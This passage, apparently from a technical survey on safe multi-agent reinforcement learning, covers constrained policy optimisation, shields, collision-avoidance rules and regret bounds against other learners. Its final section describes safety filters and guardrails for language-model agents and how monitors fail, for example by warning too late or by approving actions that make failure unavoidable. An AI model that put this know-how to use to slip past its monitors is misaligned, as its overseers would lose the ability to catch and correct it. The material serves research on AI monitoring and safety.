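Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, combine both remedies in an algorithm called MACPO. Each agent has its own limit on expected total cost, as in the constrained decision process from the first section. One round works as follows:

1. Estimate how each action would change the shared reward and each agent's own cost under the current policies.
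2. Put the agents in a random order.
3. Let the first agent choose the policy that most improves the reward, provided that its own cost stays within its limit and the change is too small to push any other agent over theirs.
4. Let the next agent do the same, taking into account the policies already updated and the room they have left.

The safety proof rests on a bound for each agent's cost:

new cost ≤ old cost + estimated change from the agent's own new policy + ν × (sum of all agents' policy changes)

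The algorithm measures a policy change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, taken in the state where it is largest. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The factor ν equals 4γM/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on the next step relative to this one and M is the most that a single action can move the agent's expected cost above or below its average.

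If the first joint policy meets every limit and the estimates are exact, every later joint policy does too. The guarantee therefore covers training as well as the finished policies, but only for average costs. Each agent's cost may depend on the state and its own action but not directly on another agent's action. At the crossing, the designer would have to assign the cost to the crashed state that follows when both cars go.

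These exact steps can be tiny. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, ν is 39,600. If 0.01 of room remains below the limit, one agent using all of it could raise an action's probability only from 50% to about 50.04%.

Safe steps can also lead to a poor result. With the cars at 20% and 5%, both wait in 76% of meetings. The result would be far better if one car always went and the other always yielded. But the car at 5% would first have to go less often, and the share of meetings in which exactly one car goes would fall from 23% to 20%. Neither car can improve the reward on its own without breaking the limit, so both keep their current rates.

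Taking turns can also work when the agents have different rewards, if the game is a *constrained Markov potential game*. In such a game, when one agent alone changes its policy, a single function called the potential changes by the same amount as that agent's expected reward. The agents also share limits on cost. If each car at the crossing earns 1 only when it goes and the other yields, the potential is the probability that at least one car goes.

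The algorithm starts from a safe joint policy and lets one agent at a time find its best policy within the limit while the others keep theirs fixed. If an agent updates only when it gains at least 0.01, each update raises the potential by at least 0.01. The potential can't exceed 1, so the process stops after at most 100 updates, and every joint policy it passes through is safe. The proof assumes that each agent can calculate its costs exactly and that someone makes the agents take turns. It also doesn't rule out the agents getting stuck at 20% and 5%.

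### What the neural version achieves

Exact calculations in every state are impractical for a robot, so Gu and colleagues tested a version of MACPO that uses neural networks. It estimates the average policy change from sampled states instead of finding the largest change, and it replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations. If an update still breaks a limit, a recovery step reduces the cost and ignores the reward. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out that practical updates don't guarantee safety on every run because of sampling errors, these approximations and a limited search for the step size. Even the exact theorem wouldn't guarantee safety on every run, because it limits an average.

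Gu and colleagues tested the method, with five random seeds per task, on simulated robots whose body parts were controlled by separate agents, including a many-legged "ant" that had to avoid obstacles. Measured unsafe behavior fell to zero or almost zero, while the methods without constraints far exceeded the safety limits. HAPPO, one of the unconstrained methods, earned at least as much reward on every task, so the constraints may have reduced reward. The agents also started from unsafe policies, so even the exact theorem would not have covered the start of training.

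A simpler version, MAPPO-Lagrangian, penalizes agents for unsafe behavior and increases the penalty when an agent exceeds its safety limit. It could break limits early in training, before the penalty had grown large enough, but it usually earned more reward than MACPO. It also needs less computation than MACPO, which *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as computationally demanding.

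### Checking joint actions before anyone moves

A *shield* checks actions before the agents take them, like the safety filter in the first section. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built shields for several agents that learn at once. Their joint shield works in five steps:

1. The designer supplies a coarse model of how joint actions change the situation, and a formal list of forbidden events.
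2. A program computes the states from which the agents can always avoid those events.
3. During training and use, each agent submits its intended action.
4. If the joint action could lead out of the safe states, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible.
5. Any agent whose action the shield changed receives a penalty, to discourage similar proposals.

At the crossing, this shield would let one car go and hold the other back. The proof holds for any policies, so it would still apply even though both cars had switched at once. But the model must include every way the cars could collide, and the shield must be able to check and correct both actions before either car moves.

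The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five moves each, two agents have 25 joint actions and four have 625. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues couldn't build joint shields for more than two agents on their grid maps, so they also divided the space into blocks, each with its own *factored shield*. An agent can cross a border only if both the shield it is leaving and the one it is joining allow the move. Otherwise, it stays where it is.

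Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions in experiments with two agents on four maps. Agents trained without shields averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in tests after training. The joint shield also shortened the agents' routes on three of the four maps, possibly because removing unsafe actions made learning steadier.

Factored shields prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes with four agents in two other layouts. Unshielded agents had about 207 collisions in one layout and 14,419 in the other, although they earned more reward than shielded agents in the harder layout. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tried raising the penalty for collisions instead of using a shield. With a basic learning method, this didn't reliably prevent collisions, and on two maps some agents stopped trying to reach their destinations.

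The shields were still running in the tests after training. Removing them would remove the guarantee, because the penalties only encourage agents to propose safe actions.

### Building one shield per agent

Agents can avoid constant communication if each has a shield that relies on guarantees from the others. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) demonstrates this with a line of ten simulated cars. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Once a second it chooses to accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at the same rate or hold its speed. The gap must stay above zero and below 200 metres.

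No shield can guarantee this for a middle car on its own. The car behind might ram it and disable it, and it then couldn't get out of the way if the car ahead reversed. Brorholt and colleagues therefore build the shields in order, starting from the back:

1. Give each car the goal of keeping a safe gap to the car ahead.
2. Build a shield for the rearmost car that works whatever the other cars do within the model's limits.
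3. Build the next car's shield on the assumption that the car behind won't hit it, which the previous shield guarantees.
4. Continue up the line, so that each shield relies only on guarantees already established.

The fixed order prevents circular reasoning, in which each of two shields relies on the other to work. The cars don't need to communicate while driving, but the model must cover every possible movement.

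For three cars, the researchers stopped computing a joint shield after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the computation done. When they cut the maximum gap to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate ones took 3 seconds. At the full 200 metres, a shield for one car took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for all nine controlled cars. They saw no safety violations when they tested the trained policies.

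The cars train in order from the front of the line to the back, so each learns to follow a car whose policy is finished and won't change. This order exists because the shields stop cars from affecting the ones ahead by hitting them. At a crossing where each car reacts to the other, there is no such order, and the training algorithm stops with an error. A designer could remove this circular dependence by giving one road priority, but Brorholt and colleagues call finding suitable goals for each agent "an art".

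### Splitting the duty to avoid a collision

Robots can also share the work of avoiding each other by following a common rule, which the certificate functions from the first section can provide. Suppose two robots can change speed instantly and have a free gap of h metres between them. A *shared barrier function* might let the gap shrink by at most h metres per second, so that the robots slow down as they get closer. If they split this limit equally, each may approach at up to 1 m/s when the gap is 2 metres. Each robot only has to measure the gap, apply the same rule and know how its own controls affect its motion.

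If one robot instead keeps approaching at 1.5 m/s regardless of what the other does, the other can obey its half of the rule and still be hit after about one second. To be safe, the second robot would have to take full responsibility for avoiding a collision and back away once the gap fell below 1.5 metres.

Researchers have also trained neural networks to satisfy barrier conditions, but Brorholt and colleagues point out that a training objective that only encourages safety doesn't guarantee it.

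*Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance*, or ORCA, which Jur van den Berg and colleagues developed, splits a change of velocity in the same way. Several times a second, each robot does the following:

1. Measure the position and velocity of each neighbour.
2. Find the relative velocities that would lead to contact within a chosen time.
3. Work out the smallest change that would avoid them, and take responsibility for half of it.
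4. Choose the velocity closest to the preferred one that satisfies this requirement for every neighbour.

Suppose two round robots, each 1 metre wide, drive straight at each other, each at 1 m/s, starting with their centres 7 metres apart. To avoid contact within the next four seconds, their relative velocity has to change by about 0.29 m/s, mostly sideways. Each robot makes half of this change, about 0.14 m/s, and they pass without touching.

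If only one robot follows the rule and neither corrects again, they collide, because their centres would have to pass 0.5 metres apart and the robots touch at 1 metre. The robot that follows the rule can correct again at its next measurement, but the proof no longer covers it.

ORCA doesn't require robots to communicate, but its basic proof assumes that they measure accurately and can change velocity instantly. In a dense crowd, there may be no velocity that satisfies every neighbour's requirement. The robot must then choose the least bad velocity, which isn't guaranteed to avoid a collision.

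### When learning looks like betrayal

Partners who share a goal can still confuse each other while they learn. An agent tries unusual actions to find out what works, and its partner may mistake this exploration for a lasting change in behavior. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda et al., 2026) studies this problem in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. In one version, a shared stag is worth 5 to each hunter, a hare is worth 2, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone loses 5.

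If the partner hunts the stag with probability q, hunting it too is worth 10q − 5 on average. This is better than hunting hares only if q is above 70%. At 80% the stag is worth 3, but at 68% it is worth 1.8. If q temporarily drops below 70%, a learner can therefore switch to hares, which gives its partner a reason to switch too.

Protecting each hunter against an unreliable partner seems sensible, but it can make cooperation harder to keep. A common form of robustness subtracts a penalty for how much the payoff varies. The hare always pays 2, so the penalty falls entirely on the stag:

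10q − 5 − β × 10 × √(q(1 − q)) > 2

With β = 0.5, the partner must hunt the stag more than 87% of the time, up from 70%. Ganguly and colleagues' printed formula for the new threshold gives only about 72%, because it divides by the payoff spread one time too many. Their conclusion about the direction of the effect still follows from the condition above.

They propose a different kind of robustness, which leaves the payoffs unchanged but makes the agent's learning updates from stag hunts smaller when its partner is unpredictable. They predict that this would lower the threshold from 70% to 58%, but the formula they cite gives 68%. In their main experiment, the learner with smaller updates kept hunting the stag, while a standard learner did so about 63% of the time.

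The partner in that experiment chose randomly and didn't learn, so the test doesn't show that two learners would stabilise each other. The paper also calls the damped version risk-averse in the theory and risk-seeking in the experiment. In a separate test with 40% partner noise, cooperation fell to about 50% for learners that penalised variable payoffs, which supports the warning. Cooperation stayed above 90% for ordinary learners, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ordinary learning makes cooperation collapse.

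The Stag Hunt has no safety limit, and an agent that gives up on the stag loses reward but doesn't cause an accident. At the crossing, a cautious car that treats its partner as unreliable waits. The finding matters for safety when agents must cooperate to prevent an accident, such as when two robots carry a heavy load and one lets go because the other seems unreliable. The finding doesn't apply to the worst-case filters from earlier sections, which have to keep an agent safe without its partner's help.

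### When one agent changes alone

If one designer builds all the agents, they can all start out in the scheme, but later one may break, get a software update or be replaced by another company's model. The table is based on the assumptions in the proofs.

| Scheme | One agent retrains within the scheme | An agent outside the scheme replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact MACPO | Average costs stay within limits if it respects every agent's limit and the step-size rule | No guarantee |
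| Joint shield | Still safe, because the shield checks every action | No guarantee, because the shield can't correct the newcomer |
| One shield per car | Still safe while its shield runs | The car ahead loses its protection from behind |
| Shared barrier or ORCA | Still safe if it follows the rule | The other agents' half of the effort may be too little |

Suppose the company replaces the car that goes in 5% of meetings at the crossing with one that goes in 50%. The other car still goes in 20%, so the two now collide in 10% of meetings, ten times the limit. MACPO would not have allowed such a large change in one step.

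When a new car replaces one in the line, the cars behind it stay safe only if it keeps to the accelerations in the model. If it brakes harder, the follower's gap may be too short, as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety when the front car brakes harder than assumed. A car that leaves without being replaced does less harm because its follower gains the safe gap that was ahead of it, though the new gap could exceed 200 metres.

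The designer can restore the guarantee by treating the outsider as a worst-case opponent, but the remaining agents would then have to do all the avoiding.

Retraining can also bring back the original problem with the two cars. Suppose separate teams maintain them, and each team retrains its car every week against the other's last release. Both new versions could pass their tests and then crash into each other. The company can prevent this by releasing one car at a time and testing the pair that will be on the road before each release, but only because it controls both release schedules.

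## What can be guaranteed against learners nobody controls?

A developer whose cars share the road with a rival's robotaxis can't decide when those robotaxis retrain or what they train for. Like trading programs and people, the robotaxis learn to pursue their own goals. A worst-case safe set still protects against all of these learners, but only if the bound assumed on their actions leaves the car room to move. The theory of *online learning* gives a weaker guarantee, which allows a system to make mistakes while it learns but limits what those mistakes add up to.

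### Two running totals

Researchers in online learning evaluate a learner over T rounds. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the fixed policy that would have done best over the same rounds. *Cumulative constraint violation* adds up how far the learner's costs exceeded their limit. Researchers want both totals to grow more slowly than T, or *sublinearly*, because the averages per round then fall towards zero.

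The average number of failures per encounter can fall while the total keeps growing. Suppose that each collision adds 1 to the violation, and that the total violation after T encounters is at most √T. This bound allows 1,000 collisions in a million encounters, which the fleet in the step-out example would reach in ten days. The allowed rate falls to the certified 1 in 10,000 only after 100 million encounters, or 1,000 days, and by then the bound allows 10,000 collisions. Because the bound limits only the final total, most of these collisions could happen on a single day. Actual bounds multiply the square root by a constant, which usually grows with the number of states and actions.

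It also matters how violations are added up. Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, let good episodes offset bad ones. If the limit is a 1% chance of collision per episode, 500 episodes at 0% and 500 at 2% add up to no violation. This suits their example of energy systems, where supply and demand only have to balance in the long run, but not driving, where a safe trip doesn't undo a crash. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, count only the amount above the limit, so violations over the same 1,000 episodes would add up to 5. Even their measure uses expected costs, so an episode with a 1% risk counts as no violation even if it ends in a crash.

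Regret is a weaker measure when other agents react, because the comparison with the best fixed policy assumes they would have acted the same way under that policy. The crowd tests that replay recorded pedestrians make the same assumption. Suppose a car holds its course in 1% of conflicts, and pedestrians therefore wait. Against those same pedestrians, a car that always yielded would have done better by avoiding the confrontations, but in reality pedestrians would have stopped waiting for it.

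Stradi and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Mannor and colleagues that no learner can keep both total regret and total violation sublinear if an adversary can change the constraints arbitrarily from round to round. Some algorithms therefore compete with only a fraction of the best reward. If some strategy always satisfies the constraints with a margin of ρ, that fraction is ρ/(1 + ρ). A margin of 0.1 guarantees about 9% of the best reward, and the largest possible margin, 1, guarantees half.

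Measurement noise can force a similar choice even if the constraint never changes. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) compares an environment where the learner may act at full strength with one where it may not act at all. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the learner must keep its expected violation within 1,000 over a million rounds in both environments. Its regret can then reach at least 4,600, because the constraints differ by only 0.002 per round and the noise hides the difference for much of the run. If the permitted violation grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, T, this lower bound on regret grows in proportion to T.

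### Why the best policy in hindsight can be out of reach

Some algorithms achieve sublinear regret when an adversary changes only the losses and the transition model stays fixed. Other drivers on the road also change the transitions, which makes the problem much harder.

In 2013, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, studied an *oblivious* adversary, which fixes every transition model and loss function before the first round. The learner sees both in full after each round. Their algorithm's expected regret against any of N policies is at most

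(4 + 2τ²) × √(T × ln N) + ln N

provided that the effects of the starting state fade at a steady rate under every policy. The number τ measures how many rounds this takes. With 1,000 policies, a million rounds and losses between 0 and 1, the average regret is at most 0.03 per round if τ is 2. If τ is 10, the limit is 0.54, which promises very little. A crash that permanently disables the car breaks the condition if a careful policy could have avoided it, since the difference between the two outcomes never fades.

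Without that condition, the obstacle is computation. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues consider a learner that chooses a route through a new map each round and then learns the loss assigned to each road. They prove that an efficient algorithm with low regret would also solve *learning parity with noise*. There, each example is a string of bits, labelled by whether a secret subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the task is to predict labels about as well as one could using the best subset. Cryptographers have built codes on the belief that no fast method exists. The proof needs an adversary that controls both the maps and the losses. If either is random, or if the adversary has only a few maps to choose from, efficient algorithms exist.

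Unlimited computing power doesn't help a learner that can't see its opponent's actions. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove this with a game that works like a combination lock. The learner makes one of two choices at each step and gets the high reward only if every choice is right. The opponent scrambles the states at random in every episode, so the learner can't tell which choice was wrong. A three-second driving encounter with ten decisions a second has 30 steps and about a billion combinations, so regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes until there have been roughly a billion of them. The proof rules out an algorithm that works against every opponent, but ordinary drivers don't behave like this lock, and learning may still go well against typical opponents.

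Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, prove that even when the learner sees the opponent's actions, regret can grow exponentially with H against an opponent whose policy never changes but depends on what happened earlier in the episode. The learner can treat an opponent with a fixed reaction to the current state as part of the transition model, as in the first section, but here the opponent's memory is a hidden state. A similar bound holds for an opponent with no memory that picks one of H policies at random for each episode, because the learner doesn't know which policy it is facing.

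It helps if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, because the policy also shows what the opponent would have done in situations that never came up. Liu and colleagues then achieve regret that grows as √K over K episodes, measured against the best policy that reacts only to the current state, whatever the opponent does. The learner can match policies that also use the episode's history only if the opponent draws on a small set of policies. Even with revealed policies, known rules and a small known set of opponents, the problem is still computationally hard. An efficient algorithm with sublinear regret would imply fast randomised solutions to a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

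Jointly trained agents escape these results because one designer chooses the learning rule for every player.

### Securing the minimax value

The *minimax value* is the most that a player can guarantee against the worst possible opponent. Liu and colleagues contrast it with the result of the best policy in hindsight, using rock-paper-scissors against someone who plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second. Over 1,000 games, a player who always chose paper would win 500 and draw 500. A player who chose at random would win and lose equally often on average against any opponent, which is the minimax value. A learner has to work out what this particular opponent is doing to match the best policy in hindsight, but not to secure the minimax value.

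Tian, Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that does this without seeing the opponent's actions. In each state, it keeps a weight for each of its own actions and updates the weights using the return it receives and the estimated value of the next state. It doesn't estimate the transition model, which would require seeing the opponent's actions. Over K episodes, its total shortfall from the minimax value grows as K^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million episodes, or 0.01 per episode. Other algorithms that see the opponent's actions reduce the growth to √K, or 1,000 over a million episodes, but their bounds increase with the number of actions available to the opponent.

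In the combination-lock game, a learner that never finds the combination can still achieve the minimax value, because the opponent could have withheld the high reward altogether. The minimax value is just as undemanding for a car that others could ram at any time. The learner also approaches this value by trial and error, so if the losses are collisions, any shortfall while it learns means additional real collisions.

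### Budgets for change

Most road users don't behave like adversaries, and their habits may change only slowly. A *variation budget* B limits the total change over the whole run. This total is the sum of the largest changes in transition probabilities, rewards and costs between each pair of consecutive episodes. In the step-out example, the share of pedestrians who step out rises from 5% to 50%, and the share who wait falls by the same amount. This adds 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9 to the total, whether it happens overnight or over a year. With such a budget, researchers usually measure *dynamic regret*, which *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines by comparing the learner in each episode with the best policy for that episode.

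Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, deal with change by discarding old data on a schedule:

1. Divide the K episodes into frames of K^0.6 / B^(2/3) episodes each.
2. Within a frame, estimate each action's value for reward and for safety, with an allowance for changes during the frame.
3. At the end of the frame, put more weight on safety if the results fell short of a target slightly stricter than the real one, and less if they exceeded it.
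4. Delete the estimates, keep the weight and start the next frame.

With a million episodes and a budget of 1, a frame has about 4,000 episodes. With a budget of 8, it has about 1,000.

Wei and colleagues prove that regret grows as K^(4/5) × B^(1/3) and that the expected total violation is zero. Good episodes can offset bad ones in that total, and the zero holds only when K is large enough. For a toy problem with two states, two actions, one step per episode and the widest possible safety margin, the theorem requires about 10^38 episodes. No fleet could rely on this proof, although algorithms often do well with far less data than their proofs require. The method also requires B as an input. If B is unknown, a second learner can try out different frame lengths, but regret then grows as K^(8/9).

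Ding and Lavaei's method also restarts on a schedule and assumes a known budget. It requires that some policy be able to satisfy the constraint in every episode, which other agents can prevent, for example when a crowd closes every gap. The developer must also know either how much the constraints and transitions change between restarts or a margin by which some policy always satisfies the constraint.

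A budget limits how much the other learners change, but not when. Suppose a rival's car gives way at a merge 10,000 times, refuses once and then gives way again. The refusal uses 2 units of budget and the return to normal uses 2 more. One bad merge hardly affects the long-run average, but a car that relied on the rival to give way could crash.

The learner can also cause the changes that use up the budget. Suppose that after each restart the car tries unfamiliar manoeuvres, half of the pedestrians start stepping out, and the share stepping out falls back to 5% once the car settles down. Each frame then uses 1.8 units. An assumed budget of 1 divides a million episodes into about 250 frames, which together use about 450 units. Recalculating with a budget of 450 shortens the frames to about 68 episodes, and the extra restarts raise the budget needed to about 27,000. After two more recalculations,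 the formula gives frames shorter than one episode.

Stradi and colleagues instead measure change by a *corruption level* C, which adds up how far the constraints are from one fixed reference in every round. If a constraint moves by 0.45 halfway through a million rounds and stays there, the move counts as 0.45 against a variation budget, but C is 225,000. Their measure therefore suits brief interference better than lasting changes of habit. If the learner sees the results of every possible action, regret and violation grow as √T + C, and the algorithm doesn't need to be given C. A car usually observes only the result of the action it took, and in that case the violation bound stays the same but the regret bound becomes √T + C√T. With C at 100 and a million rounds, the regret bound rises from 1,100 to 101,000, ignoring constants.

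### Modelling and steering another learner

A developer who could model a particular opponent's learning rule might predict how its policy will change. But Lin and colleagues point out that the available data come from policies that keep changing, so even a long record may describe a policy the opponent no longer uses.

In 2020, Annie Xie and colleagues trained robots to summarise a partner's behaviour in one encounter as a short list of numbers, called a *latent strategy*, and to predict the partner's strategy in the next. Because the robot maximised its reward over many encounters, it could also learn to influence the partner. In one experiment, two robot arms played air hockey, and the learner came to anticipate and influence where its opponent would shoot next. A 2021 follow-up by Woodrow Wang and colleagues added a reward for keeping the partner's strategy the same between encounters,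 which makes the partner easier to predict.

In *opponent shaping*, an agent tries to influence how another agent learns. In a method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, an agent calculates how its own policy would change the other agent's next update and accounts for that effect in its own update. Two such agents learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners mostly betrayed each other. These experiments measured reward, and none of the three methods comes with a proof that the agent stays within a safety limit while it steers the other.

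An invented example shows why such a proof would be hard to get. A rival's car pushes in first in 20% of merges. Pushing in is worth 1 to the rival if the developer's car yields and −4 if both have to brake hard. Each week, the rival changes its rate of pushing in by 0.1 times its average gain from doing so. If the developer's car always yields, the rate rises by 10 percentage points a week. If it yields only 70% of the time, the average gain is −0.5 and the rate falls by 5 points a week, reaching zero after four weeks. In the first week, though, both cars brake hard in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of merges. The developer's car discourages the rival by creating the dangerous situations that a safety guarantee should prevent. If the rival learns a tenth as fast as the developer assumed, it takes 40 weeks to stop pushing in.

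Lin and colleagues suggest making policies readable, so agents don't have to infer them. In their method, a language model reads the other agent's source code, writes a program that responds to it, and improves that program using game results and software tests. The method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together on a grid. Published code would supply the revealed policies that Liu and colleagues' algorithms need. But no general procedure can verify what an arbitrary program will do, and Lin and colleagues rely on a language model's approximate reading instead. A developer would also have to check that the rival's cars run the code the rival published.

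### Learning an equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns one when the transition probabilities are unknown. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning here that the answer is within a chosen error with a chosen probability. The method covers two players who move at the same time and may have different goals. It keeps a set of transition models that fit the data, sends both players to the least-sampled combinations of state and joint action, and stops once the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

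The algorithm returns either an approximate equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, or a certificate that no exact equilibrium exists among policies that depend only on the current state. If such an exact equilibrium exists, the players' combined reward is also within ε of the best equilibrium's. The certificate is reliable, but the algorithm may not issue one every time an exact equilibrium doesn't exist.

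The number of trial runs in the bound grows with the fourth power of the horizon H and with 1/ε², where ε is the error. For 20 states, nine joint actions, a horizon of ten steps, rewards of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, the bound is 36 billion runs, ignoring constants and logarithms. This assumes that the exploration can reach each relevant combination with a probability of at least 10%.

One central learner controls both players during these runs, which a developer can arrange in a simulator but not with a rival's car. After the runs, the result describes what happens if both sides play the equilibrium, but a rival that is still learning may not play it. Even equilibrium play does not guarantee safety. In the crossing game Sequential Chicken, for example, it includes occasional collisions.

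### Averages, equilibria and single steps

| Guarantee | What it limits | What the others may do |
|---|---|---|
| Regret against the minimax value | Average shortfall over many episodes | Anything the game allows |
| √K regret against the best policy in hindsight (Liu and colleagues) | Average shortfall over many episodes | Anything, if they reveal their policies afterwards |
| Variation budget | Long-run average reward and cost | Change by a limited total amount |
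| Learned equilibrium | Each player's gain from deviating alone | Play the equilibrium |
| Worst-case safety filter | Failure at any step | Anything within the action bound |

A developer can combine a regret bound with a safety guarantee by training the learner behind a safety filter, as the jointly trained agents did with their shields. If the filter's response depends only on the current state and the proposed action, it becomes part of the game's transition model, and a bound on regret against the minimax value applies to the filtered game. The car can then learn to drive as well as the filter permits without having to crash to learn what works. Where the action bound leaves no safe move, as in a dense crowd, the filter can't guarantee safety, and the developer has only a guarantee about average performance.

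## How are safety filters applied to language-model agents?

A *language-model agent* is a program built on a language model that can take actions, such as a shopping assistant that writes sentences, clicks buttons and buys things. It has no position, speed or brakes, and whether its actions do harm often depends on what a person does next. Most *guardrails*, the checks developers put around these models, classify text as acceptable or unacceptable and block the unacceptable text. A safety filter also checks whether an action would make a later failure unavoidable, and has a fallback policy ready. Some researchers are now adapting safety filters to language models.

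### The human-AI safety game

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, describe an interaction between a person and an AI system with three states:

- the world state, such as what is in the kitchen and whether the microwave is on;
- the person's internal state, meaning their beliefs and intentions;
- the AI's internal state, meaning the numbers in which a neural network encodes the conversation and anything else it has observed.

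A failure is any combination of world state and personal state that violates one of the person's critical needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined. The AI has direct access only to its own state, so the filter uses an *inferred failure set*, which contains the internal states in which the AI judges that a failure may have occurred.

The action bound also depends on the AI's internal state. Designers can allow any action a person could take, or exclude some, such as knowingly doing something harmful. They then compute the safe set from the same worst-case game as in the pursuit example, applying the Isaacs equation to the AI's internal states instead of positions on a floor.

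Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help making popcorn while the child's parents are out. The chatbot says to put the kernels in a bowl and the bowl in the microwave. Neither instruction looks harmful, but the child might choose a metal bowl, which can spark and start a fire. A filter that looks ahead would change the first instruction to "take a microwave-safe bowl".

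The new wording helps only if the bound assumes that a child who has heard the warning will follow it, since the child can still pick up a metal bowl. If the bound included everything a child could do, neither replying nor staying silent would be safe, because the child could use a metal bowl without asking anyone. A child who doesn't know that "microwave-safe" rules out metal could also break the narrower bound by mistake.

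### What the theorem guarantees

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a filter keeps the AI's internal state out of the inferred failure set forever, whatever the underlying model proposes, under four premises:

1. The monitor judges the starting state safe under the fallback policy.
2. The monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback policy could still keep the interaction safe after each proposed action.
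3. The person always stays within the action bound.
4. The AI's model correctly describes how its internal state changes during the interaction.

The fallback policy doesn't have to be good for the AI to be safe. If the policy can recover from only a few situations, an accurate monitor will intervene early and often, which makes the AI less useful.

The conclusion applies only to failure as the AI represents it. If a chatbot can't detect that its racist remark hurt the user, its internal state can stay outside the inferred failure set. The same applies to a chatbot that doesn't know metal is dangerous in a microwave. Bajcsy and Fisac report that GPT-4 mentioned bowls that aren't microwave-safe when asked whether the popcorn conversation could have led to harm, but they call this evidence anecdotal. They also expect learned systems to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

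### Learning from outcomes

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a working guardrail called ReGuard. All four researchers behind SLIDE, including Bajcsy and Fisac, were on the team. The team points out that refusing to act can itself be dangerous. If an agent steering a car refuses to answer as the car approaches an obstacle, the car hits it.

Their simulated online shop has a similar problem. The agent must bring a shopping cart's total below a $50 budget, and it can remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose the cart holds five items at $15 and five at $9, for a total of $120. Removing the five expensive items leaves $45. Removing a $9 item first lowers the total and looks harmless, but it makes failure unavoidable because the lowest total the agent can then reach is $51. Refusing to remove anything also fails, because the total stays at $120.

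ReGuard learns from such outcomes in a simulator. It is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, that reads a text description of the situation. A language model normally gives every possible next word or word fragment a score. Training changes these scores so that they estimate how close to failure the agent will come if it takes an action and then acts as safely as it can. ReGuard allows a proposed action if its score is positive and otherwise substitutes its own choice. The same guardrail can therefore protect different agents without access to their internals.

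The training equation is

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s') + γ · min{ ℓ(s'), max_a' Q(z', a') }

Here z is the AI's internal state, a is its action, s' and z' are the next world state and internal state, and ℓ is the safety margin, such as the budget minus the cart total. The discount factor γ is 0.99. With γ = 1, the equation can have many solutions. For example, if the margin stays at 1 forever, Q = min{1, Q} holds for Q = 1, 0.5 or −3. With γ = 0.99, only Q = 1 works, so standard learning methods can find the answer.

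Discounting also makes distant failures count for less. If the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure permanently drops it to −1, Q is positive whenever the failure is at least 70 steps away. For an agent that works for hundreds of steps, the filter could therefore approve an action that makes failure unavoidable. The driving tests used a version of the equation that also requires reaching a goal, so the 70-step figure doesn't apply to them.

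### Driving and shopping tests

In the first test, a simulated car travels at 10 m/s along a track with two fixed obstacles. Every half second, the controller steers left, right or straight ahead. The table shows what happened when each system steered the car by itself.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy that sees the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
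| Same small model, trained on a language model's judgement of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the policy with exact information. It also outperformed the larger models, which is less surprising because they had no training on this task and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. These models are also older, so the test provides little evidence of how current ones would perform.

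A version of the small model trained on single actions reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when its labels came from the policy with exact information. Judging one action at a time can therefore work if the judge has information about long-term consequences, which the language model used as judge lacked.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect three Llama models that were steering the car. ReGuard raised the models' success rates more than any other guardrail in the test. The researchers also tested Llama Guard, a widely used text classifier, which they had retrained to predict whether the next step would cause a failure. The retrained Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused an action.

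Replacing refusal with a good recovery policy hardly helped, because Llama Guard's warnings came too late. The car has a turning radius of 12 metres and the obstacles have a radius of 10 metres, so a car heading for the centre of an obstacle must start turning at least 8.4 metres before the edge. The car covers 5 metres per step, so a monitor that checks only one step ahead raises an alarm only when the edge is within 5 metres.

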